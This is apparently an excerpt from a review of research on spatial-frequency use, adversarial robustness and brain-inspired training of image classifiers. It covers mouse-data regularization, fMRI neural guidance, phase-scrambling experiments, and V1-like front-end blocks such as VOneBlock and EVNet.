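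A correlational test would need networks of similar accuracy, because accuracy limits error consistency. Adversarially trained networks would need a separate analysis, and the analysis would have to be repeated within each architecture. The 17 image sets already include the necessary human data. On the sets with noise or filtering, however, error consistency would partly measure frequency use again, so the sketches, silhouettes and stylized pictures would provide more independent evidence.

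## Changing a model's frequency use to test for cause

When frequency use and generalization are correlated across many networks, a third property may be causing both. To test whether frequency use affects generalization, researchers have to change it deliberately and measure the effect. Blur training is a crude way to do this because it weakens all fine detail at once. Other experiments, which grew out of attempts to make networks more like brains, target particular frequency bands or build a fixed first stage with chosen tuning. They mostly measure adversarial robustness as the outcome.

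### The low-frequency hypothesis

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet pictures and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in their visual cortex. For each pair of pictures they computed a similarity S between the two patterns of neural activity, from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify small greyscale pictures from CIFAR-10 while matching its own similarities to those of the mice:

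L = L_task + α[arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

Here L_task is the ordinary classification loss, α sets the strength of the second term, and the arctanh function stretches differences near −1 and 1. The recordings were too noisy to use directly, so S_mouse came from a small network that predicted the neurons' responses.

When the researchers added their strongest random noise to the test pictures, the mouse-trained network classified about 50% of them correctly, and an ordinary network about 20%. Training with shuffled mouse similarities, or with similarities from another image classifier, helped less. The mouse-trained network also resisted adversarial attacks better.

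In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) argued that the robustness a network gains from training with mouse neural data comes partly from a preference for low spatial frequencies, inherited from that data. They tested this with hybrid images, which combine the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another, to see which of the two a network followed. They also examined publicly available networks made robust by adversarial training or data augmentation, and all of these preferred low frequencies more strongly. Finally, they blurred images before classification, which protected networks against both adversarial attacks and common corruptions.

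Only the blurring experiment changes frequency use, and its result has more than one explanation. A blur deletes much of the high-frequency noise or attack before the network receives it, so accuracy can rise even if the network still relies on the same frequencies. A blur built into the network also weakens the high-frequency part of the gradient, which both training and attacks rely on. Shao and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell a useful frequency preference from a change in the gradients.

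The choice of animal also matters. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) note in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* that mice have much poorer visual acuity than macaques or people. A network that imitates mouse vision may rely on coarse structure because mice see little fine detail.

### Networks guided by human brain scans

Human data avoid that problem. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used fMRI scans of a volunteer viewing photographs. For each of seven visual regions, they trained a network on 8,859 of the photographs to predict the region's response to a new image, and tested it on another 982. The regions were the early visual areas V1, V2 and V4 and the later areas LO, VO, PHC and TO.

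The researchers then trained a ResNet-18 to classify photographs from 50 ImageNet categories while a second output reproduced the predicted response of one region:

L = L_task + α‖f(x) − g(x)‖²

where f(x) is the second output for image x and g(x) is the predicted brain response. They call this neural guidance.

Networks guided by V1 or V2 resisted adversarial attacks better than unguided ones. Robustness was higher with guidance from V4, higher again with LO, VO and PHC, and highest with TO. The same order appeared with other attacks, on smaller images from CIFAR-100 and in a captioning task. Guidance by later regions also raised shape bias. Controls that used an untrained predictor, or paired the V1 or TO predictor with the wrong images, gave no comparable gain in robustness.

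The ranking of the regions is less certain than the benefit of guidance. TO may have helped most because it had the cleanest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictor, which gave the network better data. The main results also come from one volunteer, although three others showed a similar ranking.

In a 2026 study, Shao and colleagues analysed the attacks on these networks. Guiding the networks with later brain regions shifted the attack energy towards both the human recognition band and the lowest frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per image. Robustness correlated with both shifts, so either might explain the gains.

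Earlier low-frequency experiments could not separate the effect of low frequencies from that of the human band, because a blur removes fine detail gradually. Shao and colleagues report that a Gaussian blur of 1.5 pixels worked best in the 2023 experiments. In a 224-pixel image, that blur keeps 50% of the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and 25% at 39.6, the centre of the human band. Some of the benefit credited to low frequencies might therefore have come from the human band.

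Shao and colleagues' second reason to suspect the human band rests on a misreading. They write that Subramanian and colleagues found greater robustness in networks that concentrate on this band, but Subramanian and colleagues reported nearly the reverse. Their more robust adversarially trained networks had wider, less human-like channels.

### Scrambling everything outside a band

To impose a frequency preference, Shao and colleagues altered some of the training images and left the test images alone. They kept each image's amplitudes and randomized the phases outside a chosen band. If φ is the original phase of a wave and φ_r a random one, the new phase is the angle of

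M e^(iφ) + (1 − M) e^(iφ_r)

where the mask M runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the wave's frequency. At M = 1 the wave keeps its phase, at M = 0 it gets a random one, and at M = 1/2 it gets the phase halfway between them.

Because the scrambled waves keep their natural energy, they act like noise, and a network that relies on them makes mistakes during training. Filtering only removes them, so the network can still use fine detail wherever it remains. When Shao and colleagues tried filtering, the human-band filter only slightly changed which frequencies the networks relied on, the filter for the lowest frequencies mostly shifted their reliance outside the target range, and no network became more robust.

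The mask for the human band is

M(f) = exp(−(log₂ f − μ)²/(2σ²))

with μ = 4.5 and σ = 0.4246, values taken from the channel that Subramanian and colleagues fitted. As printed, the formula centres the mask on 2^4.5, or about 23 cycles per image, which lies below the human band. In the original fit, however, μ counts octaves above 1.75 cycles per image, and 1.75 × 2^4.5 is 39.6. The code probably used that centre, since the trained networks did become more reliant on the intended band.

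Three other masks kept low frequencies. The first kept only those below 3.5 cycles per image, which excluded the human band. The second followed the frequency response of the 1.5-pixel blur, and the third varied between images, following the blur schedules of Jang and Tong. The second and third kept part of the human band.

Shao and colleagues scrambled 30% of the training images for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one, except with the varying mask. Its listed probabilities add up to about 31% of images in the weak version and 80% in the strong one, so its strong version scrambled a much larger share of images than the other strong versions did.

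For each condition, they trained five ResNet-18 networks from different random starting weights on the same 50 categories as before. They attacked each network on 2,500 test images, using seven limits on the change to each pixel, from 1/255 to 7/255, and summarized its robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength.

### What the imposed preferences did

The table compares the robustness of these networks with that of networks trained on ordinary images.

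| Frequencies that kept their phases | Robustness |
|---|---|
| 28 to 56 cycles per image | lower, and lower still with the strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, 1.5-pixel blur mask | similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, varying blur mask | similar or slightly higher |
| 28 to 56 in some images, below 3.5 in others | lower |
| All except 28 to 56 | lower |
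| All except those below 3.5 | lower, by a larger margin |

The human band had the strongest correlation with robustness, but training networks to rely on it made them easier to attack. Attacks on these networks did shift into the band, so ineffective training does not explain the result. Combining the band with low frequencies did not help either, although that training produced the frequency profile closest to that of the guided networks.

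Scrambling only the human band also reduced robustness, so networks benefit from the information there. Losing the frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image reduced robustness more. The networks could also have compensated for a scrambled band by relying more on fine detail, which would itself make them easier to attack.

The harm may occur because natural images have less energy in the human band, though the experiments did not test this. If the power slope is 2.4, the human band has about a third as much energy as the octave from 1.75 to 3.5 cycles per image, so an attack of fixed size would be larger relative to the signal in the human band.

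Low frequencies did help, but Shao and colleagues consider the gain too small to explain the effect of neural guidance. The guided networks had started from pretrained weights and the others from scratch, so for a direct comparison the researchers trained more networks from pretrained weights. In the condition that kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, they scrambled 80% of the images. That network's reliance on low frequencies shifted about twice as far as the guided networks' had, but it was no more robust than any of them. With the varying mask, the shift was up to four times as large, but the network was only as robust as the one guided by LO.

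This is good evidence that guidance does more than shift frequency use, but weaker evidence that low frequencies matter little. The network trained with the varying mask used no brain data, yet it did as well as one guided by a fairly late visual region. The argument from proportions also assumes that robustness should keep growing with low-frequency reliance, but the benefit might level off after a small shift. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same work, states that the imposed biases "fail to improve" robustness. The full paper's "modest" gain describes the data better.

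#### Similarity to human brain responses

Shao and colleagues also tested whether the imposed preferences made the networks' internal representations more like the human brain's. For every pair among 1,000 photographs that the fMRI volunteer had seen, they computed the distance between the network's responses to the two photographs. They did the same for the volunteer's responses in V1, V4 and TO, then rank-correlated each region's distances with the network's. A high correlation means that pairs of photographs that evoke similar responses in the network also tend to do so in that brain region.

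Most of the networks with an imposed preference scored about the same as ordinary ones. The strong version of the varying mask raised scores slightly for V1 and V4, but they remained well below those of the guided networks. All the networks, including the ordinary ones, scored higher for TO, perhaps because later visual regions group pictures by category, as a classifier does.

The guided networks were almost bound to score high because their training pushed the layer used in this comparison towards the same volunteer's responses. Comparison with ordinary networks is fairer, and it shows that frequency preference alone made little difference.

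Shao and colleagues suggest that a network's robustness comes from how it arranges its responses. An object produces many patterns of activity as it moves, turns or changes size. If the patterns for a dog lie close together and far from those for a truck, a small change to the image is less likely to move a response from one group to the other. In earlier work, they found that guided networks have more compact and more easily separated categories, and that training a network to copy only the coarse arrangement of human responses qualitatively reproduced the robustness gains. A preference for certain frequencies could then be a by-product, because features that stay stable as an object changes tend to lie in those bands.

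### Limits of the scrambling experiments

Adversarial robustness is only one part of human-compatible generalization. For the networks with imposed preferences, Shao and colleagues did not measure shape bias, error consistency with people, or performance on sketches or silhouettes. Their results therefore do not conflict with *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, in which blurring made a network's errors more like people's. A preference for coarse structure could give a network little protection against attacks and still affect which photographs it gets wrong.

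The two studies also measured frequency use differently: Subramanian and colleagues found the human band by masking, while Shao and colleagues checked their manipulation with the spectra of adversarial attacks. These measures can disagree, and nobody has reported whether training on scrambled images gave the networks a recognition channel one octave wide. The experiment therefore shows what happens when attacks shift towards the human band, but not necessarily what happens when a network uses frequencies as humans do.

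Training on altered images also shifts the whole network's frequency preference in one direction. In the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons prefer different frequencies, and later regions have more neurons that prefer low frequencies but still have others. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this variety, which may come more from the structure of the visual system than from experience, could be what matters. Testing this would require changing the network's architecture.

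### Building V1 into the first stage

In 2020, Dapello and colleagues found that, across 30 networks, those that better predicted the responses of neurons in macaque V1 tended to be more accurate under weak adversarial attacks (r = 0.85, or 0.73 without the adversarially trained networks). To test for cause, they then replaced the first layers of ordinary networks with a fixed model of V1, called a VOneBlock, and trained only the remaining layers.

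The block first scans the image with striped filters of many orientations, sizes and spatial frequencies, with settings drawn at random from distributions measured in V1. Half of the 512 filter channels then behave like simple cells and half like complex cells. Finally, the block adds random noise to each unit with a variance equal to the unit's activity, much as real neurons' responses vary from one viewing to the next.

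In a ResNet-50, the block raised accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 51.1% and on corrupted images from 38.8% to 40.0%, but lowered it on ordinary images from 75.6% to 71.7%. Dapello and colleagues then removed or altered one component at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the full block.

| Change to the block | Under attack | Corrupted images | Ordinary images |
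|---|---|---|---|
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Filter settings spread evenly, not as in V1 | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Dapello and colleagues assumed that an image spans 8 degrees, so 2 cycles per degree is 16 cycles per image. The network in the first row therefore had no first-stage filters tuned to the human recognition band. It lost about as much accuracy on ordinary images as under attack, and its accuracy under attack stayed at about 71% of its ordinary accuracy. Strongly shifting the network towards low frequencies thus left this relative robustness unchanged, whereas removing the noise cut it to about 28%.

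Adding the noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the full block's gain, so noise alone does not explain the improvement. When Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off during the attack, the network kept more than half of its gain, which suggests that the noise not only disrupted the attack but also changed the later layers during training.

Accurate frequency tuning may matter more for corrupted images. Dapello and colleagues' network scored 1.1 points lower on these images when its filter settings were spread evenly. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports a larger effect on a set of 64-pixel pictures, where a block with settings drawn from V1 did 8.72% better in relative terms than one with evenly spread settings. Both comparisons changed the filters' other settings along with their frequencies, so neither isolates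 the effect of spatial frequency.

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added an earlier stage that imitates the retina and the relay between the eye and the cortex. This stage adjusts for brightness and contrast, and its filters compare each point with its surroundings. They tested the resulting network, called an EVNet, against stronger attacks than Dapello and colleagues had used, so the accuracies under attack are lower.

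| Measure | ResNet-50 | With V1 block | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to V1 frequency tuning (1 is perfect) | 0.754 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| Accuracy under attack | 8.3% | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 39.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| Accuracy on cartoons, sketches and similar images | 33.3% | 37.1% | 38.1% |
| Shape bias | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |

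Adding the V1 block to the plain network improved both frequency tuning and robustness. Moving from that network to the EVNet slightly reduced the match in frequency tuning but further increased robustness and shape bias, so better frequency tuning cannot explain the second set of gains. Removing the V1 block from the EVNet barely changed overall robustness. Accuracy under a weaker set of attacks fell from 53.8% to 51.8%, and accuracy on corrupted images rose from 41.9% to 42.7%.

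The averages also hide a trade-off. The EVNet was more accurate than the plain ResNet-50 on noisy pictures (39.6% against 29.2%) but less accurate on pictures with weather effects such as fog (30.6% against 36.1%). Yin and colleagues had found the same pattern in networks whose training had made them less sensitive to high frequencies. Piper and colleagues attribute some of the EVNet's gains to low-pass filtering in its first stage, which would produce this trade-off.

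A V1-like first stage does not make the later stages brain-like. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* measures how sharply the path of a network's responses bends as an image changes gradually, as in a video. The path became straighter in deeper layers in most of the biologically inspired networks tested, but it became more curved in the later layers of a network with a VOneBlock, which is a V1-like first stage.
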